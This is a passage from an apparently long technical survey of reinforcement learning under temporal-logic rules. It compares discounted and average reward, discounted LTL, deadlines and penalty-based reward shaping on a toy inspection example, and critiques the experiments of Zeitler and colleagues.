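Zeitler and colleagues prove that stationary policies suffice in another way, which gives a stronger result. They convert the switching policy into a stationary policy with exactly the same value. The conversion counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

y(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at step t and takes a).

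These numbers are called the occupancy measure of the policy. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, describe them as discounted expected numbers of visits. They determine the value of the policy, because the expected discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) · y(s, a) over all states and actions. The stationary policy takes action a in state s with probability

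y(s, a) / Σ_b y(s, b),

so it reproduces the proportions in which the original policy used the actions over the whole run.

This policy also has the same occupancy measure as the original. The discounted visits to a state equal γ times the discounted flow into it from all states, plus 1 if it is the start state. For fixed action proportions, these balance equations have only one solution. Both policies satisfy them with the same proportions, so they have the same discounted visits and value.

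For the switching policy with k = 44, the counts are about 9.903 for "work", 0.051 for "go" and 0.046 for "return". They add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). The stationary policy therefore goes to C with probability 0.051/(9.903 + 0.051), or about 0.0051. Its value is 9.903, the same as that of the switching policy. The switching policy works for 44 steps and then only makes trips, while the stationary policy spreads its trips over the whole run.

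Equal value does not guarantee that the stationary policy keeps the rule, because discounted counts barely depend on the distant future, which is all that matters for the rule. Zeitler and colleagues therefore need a separate argument, based on recurrent classes. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once it enters, and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the agent ends up in some recurrent class with probability one. It therefore keeps the rule almost surely if and only if every recurrent class it can reach contains a target state.

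Suppose the stationary policy could reach a recurrent class E with no target state. The stationary policy takes an action with positive probability only if the original policy sometimes takes it in the same state, so the original policy can also reach E. In E, the original policy takes only actions that the stationary policy also takes there, and none of them leads out of E. So with positive probability the original policy would enter E and never visit a target again. This contradicts the assumption that it keeps the rule, so every recurrent class the stationary policy can reach contains a target.

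Zeitler and colleagues apply the argument to the switching policy, but it uses only the fact that this policy keeps the rule. So for any policy that satisfies a Büchi condition almost surely, even one with infinite memory, there is a stationary policy that also does so and has exactly the same value.

### Rules under which something must eventually stop

The conversion mixes actions that the original policy took at different times, which can add visits to more states. This is harmless under a Büchi condition, but the extra visits can violate a rule that also requires the agent to visit some states only finitely often.

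Wen and Topcu study such rules written as Rabin conditions. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs of sets (E, F). A run satisfies it if, for at least one pair, the run visits E only finitely often and F infinitely often. A Büchi condition is a Rabin condition with a single pair in which E is empty.

One example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and the agent must visit s₀ infinitely often but s₁ only finitely often. At s₀, the only reward-optimal action may lead to s₁. If a stationary policy gives this action any positive probability, the agent visits s₁ infinitely often. A stationary policy that satisfies the rule can therefore never use the action, so its discounted reward falls short of the optimum by at least 2γ/(1 − γ), or 18 when γ = 0.9. For any ε smaller than that, no stationary policy is both ε-optimal and sure to satisfy the rule with probability one. A switching policy can be both, because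 it can take the reward-optimal action for k steps and then stop using it permanently.

Wen and Topcu also give a necessary and sufficient requirement for stationary policies to be enough, meaning that for every ε > 0 some ε-optimal stationary policy satisfies the rule almost surely. The requirement is that some stationary policy satisfies the rule almost surely and gives positive probability to at least one reward-optimal action in every state of the winning region. In an MDP with a Büchi condition, the policy that uses all the remaining actions always meets this requirement, but no policy meets it in the example with s₀ and s₁.

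This does not contradict Zeitler and colleagues, who extend their results to all ω-regular rules, including Rabin conditions. The two papers apply the word "stationary" to different models. The policy of Zeitler and colleagues is stationary on the product, where the state also records progress on the rule, so it has finite memory on the original MDP. In Wen and Topcu's example, the agent sees only s₀ and s₁ and has no such record.

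A variant of the machine shows how little memory is needed. Let rushing be harmless, so that the best reward without a rule is 30, and let the rule be "rush only finitely often". (If a rush could break the machine, an agent that always rushed would keep this rule almost surely, because sooner or later the machine would break and the rushing would end.) An agent without memory must never rush, so it earns at most 10. The automaton for the rule has a "before" state, in which rushing is allowed, and an "after" state, in which it is not. The agent chooses when to pass from "before" to "after", and it cannot go back. Suppose that at each step in "before" it makes this move with probability δ and otherwise rushes. If the move itself takes no time, the value v satisfies

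v = (1 − δ)(3 + 0.9v) + 10δ, which gives v = (3 + 7δ)/(0.1 + 0.9δ).

For δ = 0.0005 this is about 29.9, compared with 10 if the agent lacks the single bit of memory that records whether it has made the move.

In the product of the decision process and the automaton, the move between automaton states may count as a step, which discounts all later reward by one extra factor of γ. Kalagarla and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rewards after the move by γ.

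### How hard is it to compute a good policy?

Zeitler and colleagues combine these results into a polynomial-time algorithm. It computes the winning region and reports that no policy exists if the start state lies outside it. Otherwise, it uses standard methods such as linear programming to find a reward-optimal policy within the region and a policy that satisfies the rule. It then calculates k from ε and returns a switching policy, which it can convert into a stationary one through the occupancy measure. For average reward, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also guarantees a policy within ε of the best, for rules that a run still satisfies when any finite history is added before it.

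Computing the best policy becomes harder if the agent may use neither memory nor randomness. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic, stationary policies, so if any of them satisfy the rule, there is a best one among those that do. But Savas and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a policy can reach a target within a given discounted cost is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem unless P = NP.

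The proof turns a graph with n vertices into an MDP in which the agent travels from an origin to a destination and receives a penalty only on arrival. Discounting reduces the penalty for later arrivals, so the best policy takes as long as possible to arrive. The agent cannot pass through any vertex twice, because a deterministic, stationary policy would then repeat the same loop forever and never arrive. The journey therefore has at most n − 1 steps, and it reaches that length only if it visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has such a route is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. An agent with a counter could instead go round a loop a few times and then leave.

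Kalagarla and colleagues accept this difficulty and search for the best deterministic, stationary policy on the product, for any LTL rule. Their method uses two occupancy measures, a discounted one for the reward and an undiscounted one for the rule, and both must come from the same policy. For randomised policies, this requires two sets of ratios to agree, which is not a linear constraint. For deterministic policies, a yes-or-no variable for each action can enforce it, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers can handle small programs of this type, but the time they need can grow exponentially.

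The policy they find is optimal only among deterministic policies that are stationary on the product. For the machine with no extra automaton states, the only such policy that satisfies the rule goes to C at every opportunity and earns nothing, although an agent with a counter or a source of randomness can earn almost 10. The result can also depend on which automaton the designer picks for the rule, because unneeded states give the agent extra memory.

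## Does discounting let the agent put its obligations off?

Yes, discounting lets the agent put its obligations off. With γ = 0.9, the first few dozen steps determine almost all of the discounted reward, but as long as the machine stays intact, they don't affect whether the agent satisfies the rule. A trip to C reduces the discounted reward less the later it comes, so an agent judged only on these two criteria gains by waiting.

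The delay can even become permanent if the agent keeps revising its plan. Suppose that at every step it computes a new switching policy, which works for 44 steps and then switches to satisfying the rule, but carries out only the first action. Each plan would satisfy the rule almost surely if followed, but each begins with "work", so the agent works for ever and breaks the rule. A switching policy satisfies the rule only if the agent counts the 44 steps from a fixed start.

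### After step 44

The switching policy earns nothing from step 44 onwards. The agent is then at W, where another policy that keeps the rule could still earn almost 10.

The randomised policy goes to C with probability δ ≈ 0.0053 whenever it is at W. It has no memory, so its expected future reward from W is always the same, and it stays within 0.1 of the best attainable reward at every step. On average, each decision at W earns 1 − δ and takes 1 + δ steps, because a trip to C takes two steps. The long-run average reward per step is therefore (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), or about 0.99, compared with 0 for the switching policy.

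The discounted value from the start does not reflect this difference. Zeitler and colleagues' conversion turns the switching policy into a randomised one with exactly the same discounted value, but the long-run average rises from 0 to 0.99.

A discount factor closer to one does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.99 the supremum is 100, and a switching policy that may lose 1% of it can wait 459 steps before it stops earning, compared with 44 when γ = 0.9. The period over which reward matters is longer but still finite. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* adds the practical objection that learning algorithms converge more slowly and can become unstable as the discount factor approaches one.

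### Near-optimality at every step

Wen and Topcu require near-optimality from every state, which matters most in the states that the agent visits infinitely often. In their example, the system usually waits a long time before it can collect reward in a second state. The first wait lasts more than 100 steps with probability above 0.9, and the reward after such a wait is worth at most 0.9¹⁰⁰/0.1, or about 0.00027. They conclude that if one measures reward only from the start, it no longer constrains the agent at any tolerance above 0.00027. That threshold is too low because it leaves out the reward collected after shorter waits, but their conclusion holds for a tolerance of 0.1.

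If the agent must also come within ε of the best reward whenever it arrives in the second state, it has to stay there for at least log(0.1ε)/log 0.9 steps. For ε = 0.1 that is 44 steps. The agent then collects nearly the full 10 on each visit and still keeps returning to the waiting state.

Being near-optimal on each arrival is easier than being near-optimal at every step. In the machine example, an agent that repeats "work 29 times, go, return" is within 0.1 of the supremum each time it returns to W, but at the step when it leaves for C it falls at least 1.9 short. Every deterministic policy that keeps the rule has such steps. The randomised policy avoids them only because its value at W averages over both outcomes of a draw the agent has not yet made.

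For some rules, no policy is near-optimal throughout. In the variant where rushing is harmless and the rule is "rush only finitely often", the agent could at any step still earn almost 30 by rushing for a while longer. But under any policy that obeys the rule, the agent eventually becomes almost certain never to rush again, and from then on it can expect little more than 10. Such a policy counts as near-optimal throughout only on the product, where the automaton records that the agent has given up rushing and the policy is compared with what the agent can earn afterwards.

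Wen and Topcu's condition protects later reward, as they intended, but it doesn't make the agent carry out its inspections any sooner either. It puts an upper limit on δ but no lower one, so an agent that goes to C once in a billion decisions satisfies it more easily than one that goes once in 200.

### Average reward

Another way to make the distant future count is to replace the discounted sum with the mean payoff, the average reward per step over the infinite run. The rewards in any finite stretch don't affect this average, so the agent gains nothing by earning reward early and then idling.

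The best average for the machine is 1, and a policy that keeps the rule can attain it. The agent works once and makes a trip, works twice and makes a trip, then three times, and so on. After n rounds it has earned n(n + 1)/2 in n(n + 1)/2 + 2n steps, an average of

(n + 1)/(n + 5).

This is 0.73 after 10 rounds and 0.96 after 100, and it tends to 1. The agent visits C infinitely often, but the share of its time spent on these trips tends to 0.

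*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) proved that this works in general for a Büchi condition if the whole MDP is an end component containing a target. In round i, the agent first heads for a target, which takes kᵢ steps. It then pursues reward for at least i · kᵢ · β steps, where β is the largest reward in absolute value, and for long enough that its expected average comes within 1/i of the best possible. The detour and the shortfall each lower the round's average by at most 1/i, so that average is within 2/i of the best.

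For the machine, an average of at least 1 requires a counter that grows without limit. An agent with finite memory that visits C infinitely often must do so with some positive long-run frequency f, and each trip takes two steps, so its average is at most 1 − 2f. It can still come close, because repeating "work k times, go, return" averages k/(k + 2), which is more than 0.99 when k = 199. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) shows that requiring an average of at least some number can need infinite memory, while finite memory always suffices for an average strictly above it.

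Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that if some deterministic policy with finite memory attains the best average, then so does one with no memory. A bounded counter can therefore bring the agent closer to the optimum, but it can't let the agent reach an optimum that is out of reach without memory. Under discounting, an optimal policy may not exist, but if one does, it doesn't need memory. The machine does have an optimal policy for average reward, though no real device could run it for ever.

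A learning agent can approximate the growing gaps without planning them. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, the agent's state includes an extra bit that flips with a small probability β at each step. After a flip, the agent receives a penalty on every step until it reaches a target. With a fixed β, the resulting policy is near-optimal and has finite memory. It becomes optimal if β shrinks towards zero during the run. In tests on seven small models, all learned policies satisfied the rule with probability one, and six came within 0.005 of the best average reward.

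Average reward gives no weight to early steps, which discounting weights most heavily, so an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering its average. In this example, though, the agent can do well on both criteria. If it works 44 times before its first trip, 45 times before the second, and so on, it earns 9.98 in discounted reward and still averages 1.

| Policy | Keeps the rule | Discounted reward | Average reward | Longest time without an inspection |
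|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | no | 10 | 1 | for ever |
| Work 44 times, then shuttle | yes | 9.90 | 0 | 45 steps |
| Go with probability 0.0053 | almost surely | 9.90 | 0.99 | no limit |
| Work 44, 45, 46, … times between trips | yes | 9.98 | 1 | no limit |
| Work 29 times between trips | yes | 9.91 | 0.94 | 31 steps |

Among policies that keep the rule, the one that scores best on both discounted and average reward inspects less and less often. Any policy that averages 1 must inspect with a frequency that approaches zero. Using average reward stops the agent from giving up its earnings later on but, like discounting, encourages it to postpone inspections.

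### Discounting the rule itself

To make earlier inspections score higher, the designer can discount the rule as well. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) introduced a version of LTL that does this, and *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applied a close variant to MDPs. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of simply satisfying or breaking the formula, and the agent maximises the expected score. If the rule has its own discount factor λ, "eventually C" scores λⁿ when the first visit comes at step n. "Never X" scores 1 if the machine never breaks and 1 − λⁿ if it breaks at step n.

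For "visit C again and again", a stretch without C that starts at step n and lasts m steps leads to a deduction of

λⁿ(1 − λᵐ).

The score is 1 minus the largest such deduction. With λ = 0.9, an agent that alternates between W and C from the start scores 0.9. This is the maximum, because the agent cannot reach C before step 1. The switching policy first reaches C at step 45 and scores 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.009. Always working scores 0.

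The score therefore rewards promptness, but it no longer measures whether the agent keeps the rule. Suppose an agent goes to C at every opportunity up to step 21, making eleven inspections, and then works for ever without making another. It also scores 0.9, the highest possible score, because the deduction for the final stretch, which starts at step 22, is only 0.9²², less than the 0.1 already lost at the start. Even an agent that makes a single inspection at step 1 scores 0.19, more than twenty times as much as the switching policy, which keeps the rule.

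Discounting weakens safety requirements in the same way. Breaking the machine at step 50 still scores 0.995 out of 1 on "never X". Alur and colleagues give a formula that requires the agent both to stay in a state for ever and to leave it eventually. No run can satisfy this in ordinary LTL. With discounting, a run in which the agent leaves after k steps scores the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The score is highest when the two are about equal, which for λ = 0.99 means leaving after 69 steps. That may be a sensible compromise between two wishes, but it is the wrong treatment for a requirement that must hold with probability one.

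Optimal policies for discounted LTL can also need infinite memory. Alur and colleagues show that finite memory suffices when all operators in a formula share one discount factor, but may not when there are several. They present the logic chiefly as a way to make learning possible when the transition probabilities are unknown. Discounting helps with this because it gives distant events little weight.

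*DeepLTL* (2024) describes the same trade-off for agents that earn reward for progress on the rule. Ordinary discounting can lead the agent to prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. With γ = 0.9, for example, reaching a target at the next step with probability one half is worth 0.45, while certain arrival after 20 steps is worth only 0.12. An alternative, eventual discounting, applies the discount only when the agent visits a target, so time spent elsewhere does not reduce the reward. The machine's visits are then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 in total, for every policy that makes infinitely many of them. This restores the link with the rule but also the indifference to delay, since inspecting every second step and every millionth step both earn 9.

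### Deadlines

The direct remedy is for the rule to limit how long the agent may wait. LTL's "eventually" sets no limit, as *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out. Suppose the designer still forbids rushing but replaces the machine's rule with "never work more than k times without an inspection". The new rule is a safety property, because any violation shows up at a definite step. It also implies the old rule, because after k steps of work the agent must go for an inspection.

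A best policy now exists. The agent repeats "work k times, go, return", still using all the time it has, and earns

10(1 − 0.9ᵏ)/(1 − 0.9ᵏ⁺²).

This is 9.08 for k = 10, 9.91 for k = 29, and less than 0.0001 below 10 for k = 100. Wen and colleagues' grid experiment used deadlines of this kind to limit the moves between visits. The automaton for the rule contains the counter, so the best policy is deterministic and stationary on the product. Kalagarla and colleagues' method considers only such policies. It therefore earns nothing under the original rule, but it would find the best policy under the rule with a deadline.

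Deadlines can lower the score more when several obligations compete. In 2011, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues computed controllers that grant a shared resource to one client at a time and score higher for quick responses. They then required every request to be granted within n steps, where n is the number of clients. The average score fell from 1.854 to 1.850 for two clients, but from 2.520 to 2.366, or about 6%, for four. The four-client controller also grew from 8 states to 125, although some of the added states may be redundant because the tool did not simplify its output.

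The usual objection to deadlines is that they make the specification and its automaton too large. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (2015) calls it impractical to encode a fixed bound in LTL, because the automaton grows and the designer has to know in advance how long a step of the system takes. Plain LTL can count steps only by nesting the "next" operator, so a limit of 100 steps needs a hundred nested operators. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (2023) adds operators with explicit bounds to the safety fragment of LTL. Its procedure outperformed existing tools on benchmarks with large bounds, so the objection about size is now weaker.

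A designer who does not know the right limit can use Prompt-LTL. Its "prompt eventually" operator requires that some fixed bound exist without specifying it. *Prompt Delay* (2016) restates the known result that constructing a system from such a formula is no harder, in the worst case, than from an LTL formula. For the machine, this requirement excludes the policy with growing gaps and the randomised policy, which with probability one exceeds any given bound infinitely often. But every k is still allowed, so the supremum is still 10 and no policy attains it. The switching policy is also allowed, since it never goes more than 45 steps without an inspection. Prompt-LTL therefore prevents the agent from waiting ever longer, but limiting how long it can wait requires a specific number.

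Chance creates a more fundamental difficulty because it can make a deadline impossible to guarantee. Suppose "go" reaches C only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent at W. The original rule can still hold almost surely, because the agent can keep trying. No deadline can hold with probability one, however, because any fixed number of attempts may all fail. If the deadline allows 20 attempts, the chance of failure at any one inspection is about one in a million, but over an infinite run such a failure is certain to happen eventually. The winning region is therefore empty under the deadline. The designer must then either limit the number of steps before the agent sets out, which the agent controls, or accept a small probability of missing each deadline.

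Ending the whole run at a fixed horizon does not replace a deadline between visits. Alur and colleagues note that on a run of fixed length, "C again and again" and "from some moment on, always C" both mean that the agent is at C at the last step. The machine could therefore satisfy either requirement with a single trip, timed so that it is at C when the run ends.

### When waiting is harmless

Anand and colleagues see the freedom to wait as an advantage. They tested their run-time shield only on policies trained for average reward, because they regard discounted reward as the easier case. With discounting, a shield can interfere very little at first, while the agent earns most of its reward, and push the agent towards its obligations later. As they say, this does well on both criteria. It works for the same reason as the switching policy.

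Their view is right when the discount factor describes what the designer values and the obligation is not itself urgent. A robot that must return to its dock at some point can reasonably do a profitable job first. Their view is also right on the mathematical question of whether a recurring obligation lowers the attainable discounted reward.

Putting obligations off fails when discounting represents the chance that the process will end. Discounting with γ = 0.9 gives the same expected reward as no discounting in a process that stops with probability 0.1 after every step. Such a process reaches step 45 less than 1% of the time, so an agent with the switching policy would almost never inspect, even though it satisfies the rule in a model that never stops.

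Wen and Topcu's view suits systems that run indefinitely and whose reward matters as much next year as today. A policy that earns nothing after step 44 is useless for these systems, and either requiring near-optimality at every state or maximising average reward excludes it. If the inspections themselves matter, for instance because wear builds up between them, neither criterion is enough and the rule needs a deadline. In the machine example, a deadline that allows at most 29 steps of work between trips gives up less than 0.1 of the discounted reward and about 6% of the long-run average.

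## Can the rule be turned into a reward or a penalty?

Standard reinforcement-learning software maximises a single reward, so a designer may want to build the rule into the reward. This works for safety rules if the penalty for a violation is large enough. For recurring obligations, no reward attached to the machine's own states and actions is enough, and the known fix requires adding states and restricting the agent's policies.

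### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose the agent pays a penalty P in the step in which the machine breaks. An agent that rushes once and then works for as long as the machine lasts has the value

3 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 10 − qP.

Working throughout is worth 10, so rushing loses reward exactly when

P > 2/q − 9.

The threshold is 11 for q = 0.1 and 1,991 for q = 0.001, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. No single penalty therefore works for every machine, and a designer who doesn't know q cannot calculate the right penalty.

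Zeitler and colleagues restate a general result, which they credit to an earlier paper by Miller and others from the same group. If some policy satisfies a safety rule with probability one, the reward can be modified so that its maximum over all policies equals the best original reward under the rule. The best stationary policy under the rule attains this maximum.

Miller and colleagues construct such a reward explicitly. In every unsafe state, they replace the original reward with

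−r_max / (p · γⁿ · (1 − γ)),

where n is the number of states and p is the smallest probability of any path of n steps. The original rewards must not be negative. A policy that keeps the rule never collects the penalty, so its total is at least zero. A stationary policy that can break the rule does so within n steps with probability at least p. The expected penalty then exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), the most the agent could ever earn, and the total is negative. The best total is therefore at least zero exactly when some policy keeps the rule, so the same calculation also reveals whether the rule can be kept. Miller and colleagues prove this for deterministic transitions, where p = 1, and only sketch the proof for random ones.

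The formula gives a much larger penalty than necessary. For the machine with q = 0.1, n is 3, and on the least likely path the machine survives two rushes and breaks on the third, so p = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The formula gives a penalty of about 508 for every step in X. About 1.22 per step would be enough, because the agent incurs it forever and the discounted total is 9 × 1.22, or about 11.

A designer who knows how quickly mistakes lead to failure can set a much smaller penalty. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. They assume deterministic transitions, and that every such hopeless situation ends in a violation within H steps, whatever the agent does. A penalty on each step from the violation onwards then rules out unsafe actions if it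 exceeds

(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With γ = 0.995, H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, this amounts to a single penalty of about 10 at the violation. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues used the maximum episode length as n in their formula. For 400 steps and the same γ, the formula gives about 1,485.

Both formulas divide by a power of γ because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but if it falls off the near end, it gains 1 per unit of time until it hits the ground and breaks. Suppose reward at time t is weighted by e⁻ᵗ and crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time. For crossing to be the better choice, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit, and 295 if it takes 5. Massiani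 and colleagues conclude that a designer should penalise the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure, such as leaving the shelf, rather than the crash.

They also prove, again for deterministic transitions, that a finite threshold exists whenever there is an upper limit on the time from the point of no return to the failure. Any penalty above the threshold works and doesn't reduce the reward, because an agent that follows the optimal policy never incurs it.

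Learning agents do incur the penalty, however, while they are still finding out what is dangerous. When Thomas and colleagues raised the penalty for simulated walking robots, the robots fell less often during training but learned to earn reward more slowly. Miller and colleagues' trained agents kept the safety rule in every aircraft scenario tested. They earned reward by using an experimental controller, but in two scenarios a conventional look-ahead method used that controller more, so the penalty had produced safe policies that were not the best ones.

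### Penalties cannot set a small risk

In the machine example with q = 0.1, a designer who accepts a 1% chance of breaking the machine cannot get that risk by choosing the penalty P. If P is below 11, the best policy rushes at every step until the machine breaks, and if P is above 11, it never rushes. At exactly 11, rushing and working are equally good at every step, so every mixture of the two is optimal.

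Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which the best policy within a given risk budget takes a dangerous action with probability 0.1. Only one penalty makes that policy optimal, and it makes every other probability of taking the action optimal too, from 0 to 1. They conclude that penalties are suitable for a risk budget of zero, where the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP on the safe states, but not for a positive budget.

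Thomas and colleagues run into a related difficulty when they try to extend their threshold to random transitions. They count an action as safe if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of failure below p, and they require every other action to lead to failure within H steps with probability at least f. Their condition on the penalty divides by f · γᴴ − p. But they note that f cannot exceed p, which makes the divisor negative, so no penalty meets the condition. This happens because actions counted as safe can also lead to failure and incur the penalty, so a larger penalty makes both kinds of action worse. If safe actions carry no risk, as under a rule that must hold with probability one, p disappears from the condition and a finite penalty is enough.

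Constrained MDPs allow some risk by putting a budget on expected cost. But when costs are discounted, a policy that is certain to fail can meet even a small budget. Suppose the cost is 1 in the step when the machine breaks, with γ = 0.9, q = 0.1 and a budget of 0.01. One policy rushes in the first step with probability 0.1 and works from then on. Another rushes at every step with probability 0.0101. Both have an expected discounted cost of 0.01 and earn 10.11. The first breaks the machine with probability 0.01. The second breaks it with probability 1, after about 1,000 steps on average, and still meets the budget because discounting reduces the cost of late breakages to almost nothing.

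The usual way to meet such a budget is a Lagrangian method. The agent maximises

reward − λ × cost,

and the algorithm adjusts the weight λ during training, raising it when the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. In the machine example the right weight is 11, the penalty threshold. But if the agent always responded with its best policy, it would rush constantly whenever λ fell below 11 and never when λ rose above it. The weight would swing back and forth around 11 without the policy ever settling on the right mixture.

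Real learning algorithms change their policies more gradually, but similar behaviour occurs in practice. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe Lagrangian methods as prone to violations and oscillation, and as very sensitive to their parameters. Their alternative keeps the weight fixed and changes the shape of the penalty. If x is the estimated amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, the penalty is proportional to x when x is positive and to

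α(e^(x/α) − 1)

when x is negative. The second expression is below zero, so the agent gets a small reward for staying under budget. This reward levels off, which keeps the agent from becoming needlessly cautious. Earlier penalty methods, by their account, acted only after a violation had occurred.

Hazra and colleagues prove that the method solves the constrained problem if the problem meets a standard condition and the fixed weight is at least the optimal λ. Again, the designer rarely knows this penalty threshold in advance. The method may well make training more stable, but the constraint still only bounds expected cost.

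### Why a fixed bonus for inspections fails

Assume that a penalty already deters rushing. Adding a bonus b for each return from C still does not ensure that the agent both meets the recurring obligation and earns task reward. By the earlier calculation, if b is below about 2.11, the best policy never inspects, which breaks the rule. If b is above that threshold, the best policy goes to C at every opportunity and earns no task reward. At the threshold, the policy that never inspects is as good as any other.

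Changing the reward on the same states would not help. An MDP with discounted reward and no rule always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. Apart from rushing, the machine has only two such policies, "always work" and "go at every opportunity". One of these two (or rushing) is therefore optimal whatever rewards the designer assigns to the states and actions. The policies the designer wants can at best equal its value, and the agent then has no reason to prefer them.

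The designer therefore has to add states. One way is to set a deadline between inspections. This turns the obligation into a safety rule on the product, where a penalty works, but it also changes the original rule. Zeitler and colleagues found a construction that keeps it.

### A step counter, a random exit and a late penalty

The construction of Zeitler and colleagues modifies the MDP in three ways:

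1. The state records how many steps the agent has taken, up to a deadline m.
2. From step o onwards, each visit to a target moves the process, with probability ξ, into a copy of the MDP marked as a success.
3. If the process has not reached the success copy by step m, the agent pays a large penalty.

They allow policies to use the step count only during the first k steps, where k is the length of the reward-seeking phase in a switching policy that loses at most ε/2. After that, the agent must take the same action whenever it is in the same state of the original MDP, regardless of the step count or whether the process has reached the success copy. Visits count only from n steps after that phase, where n is the number of states, because an agent could make earlier visits and then stop.

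In the machine example with rushing removed, let k = 44 and ξ = 0.5. Visits count from step 46 and the deadline is step 62. An agent that works for 44 steps and then shuttles between W and C has eight chances to exit, so it misses them all with probability 1/256. Let the penalty be about 13,700, which is 20 when discounted to the start. The shuttling agent scores 9.90 − 20/256, or about 9.82. An agent that always works scores 10 − 20 = −10. The policy that keeps the rule therefore scores higher under the modified reward than the one that breaks it, and the penalty lowers its score by only 0.08.

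The general proof uses the same comparison. If a permitted policy breaks the rule, the agent has some minimum probability of being trapped by step o in a part of the MDP without targets, where it incurs the penalty. If the policy keeps the rule, the agent always has some minimum probability of reaching a target within n steps, so the chance of reaching no target by the deadline shrinks geometrically as the deadline is made later. The designer first makes the penalty large enough, after discounting to the start, to outweigh everything a rule-breaking agent could earn. The designer then makes the deadline later, raising the nominal penalty to offset the extra discounting, until agents that keep the rule almost never incur it. If any policy keeps the rule, the best permitted policy then does so and earns within ε of the supremum. Both minimum probabilities depend on the transition probabilities,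 so the designer needs to know a lower bound on these.

The restriction on policies is essential. The success copy has the original rewards and no penalty, so an agent free to change its behaviour there would work for ever and never inspect again. An ordinary MDP solver searches all policies and would find this one. The theorem therefore reduces the original problem to maximising reward within a restricted class of policies, which standard methods do not do on their own, although Zeitler and colleagues present it as a reduction to the classical problem of maximising discounted reward.

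### What happened in the 2024 experiments

Zeitler and colleagues tested penalties of this kind on four simulated tasks. In three of them, aircraft follow a leader and switch between an experimental controller, which earns reward, and a trusted one, which does not. In the first, Dubins, a single aircraft must reach a target region near the leader without getting too close to the leader. The second, Dubins+O, adds two obstacles. In the third, Fleet, two aircraft must both visit the same region repeatedly, but they violate the safety rule if they enter it together. Once both have visited, the episode ends in success with a fixed probability; otherwise, they must both visit again.

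They trained agents on the modified reward with two standard learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They gave a third algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the original reward and a limit on expected cost. The baseline was PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour but none for neglecting the target. In the table, the first number in each cell is the reward as a percentage of the maximum, and the second is the percentage of episodes in which the agent met all requirements.

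| Method | Dubins | Dubins+O | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.4 / 2 | 94.3 / 20 | 99.2 / 0 |
| PPO, modified reward | 53.1 / 100 | 89.2 / 100 | 59.4 / 100 |
| SAC, modified reward | 48.7 / 100 | 92.8 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| CPO | 40.5 / 100 | 24.3 / 0 | 22.6 / 12 |

Only PPO with the modified reward succeeded on all three tasks. It earned much less reward than the baseline on Dubins and Fleet, but only slightly less on Dubins+O. On Fleet, CPO learned to send both aircraft into the region, which sometimes met the requirements and otherwise violated safety.

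The comparison with CPO is weak. Zeitler and colleagues trained CPO for about 2 million steps and the other methods for 8 million, because CPO needed more computation. They also list a cost limit of 1 for CPO, where a violation has a cost of 1. If each episode incurs that cost at most once, the limit allows a violation in every episode.

A success rate of 100% is also much weaker evidence than it seems that a rule holds with probability one. The training curves average over 100 random starting conditions. If the figures in the table rest on a similar number of episodes, a policy that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. For every method except the baseline, the researchers also picked the version of the policy with the highest success rate, which favours lucky results. Episodes lasted at most 400 steps, so the tests could not show whether the two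 aircraft would keep taking turns for ever. If each further 400 steps carried an independent 3% risk of failure, the policy would eventually fail with probability one.

The theorem also does not cover the trained agents, because they could observe the elapsed time throughout the episode and the theorem requires them to ignore it after step k. The penalty also came from the formula for deterministic safety problems, with the episode length in place of n. The experiments show that learning with a large late penalty can work well, but they do not test the guarantee.

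In the fourth task, a satellite had to move to another orbit with as little thrust as possible. An agent exploring at random would almost never find the new orbit, so the penalty grew with the remaining distance. The best policy used 37% more energy than the theoretical minimum when it had to avoid another satellite, and 57% more when it did not. Since the task should be no harder without the other satellite, Zeitler and colleagues attribute the difference to the high variability of training. They also suspect that the penalty was so large that the agent hardly learned to save energy, which is the practical drawback of setting penalties far above their thresholds.

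### Turning the rule alone into a reward

A separate line of research leaves out the task reward and looks only for a reward that, when maximised, makes the rule as likely as possible to hold. The random exit comes from this research. In an earlier reduction, each visit to a target had a small probability of ending the run with a reward. As that probability shrinks to zero, the agent can be sure of the reward only if it keeps returning to a target.

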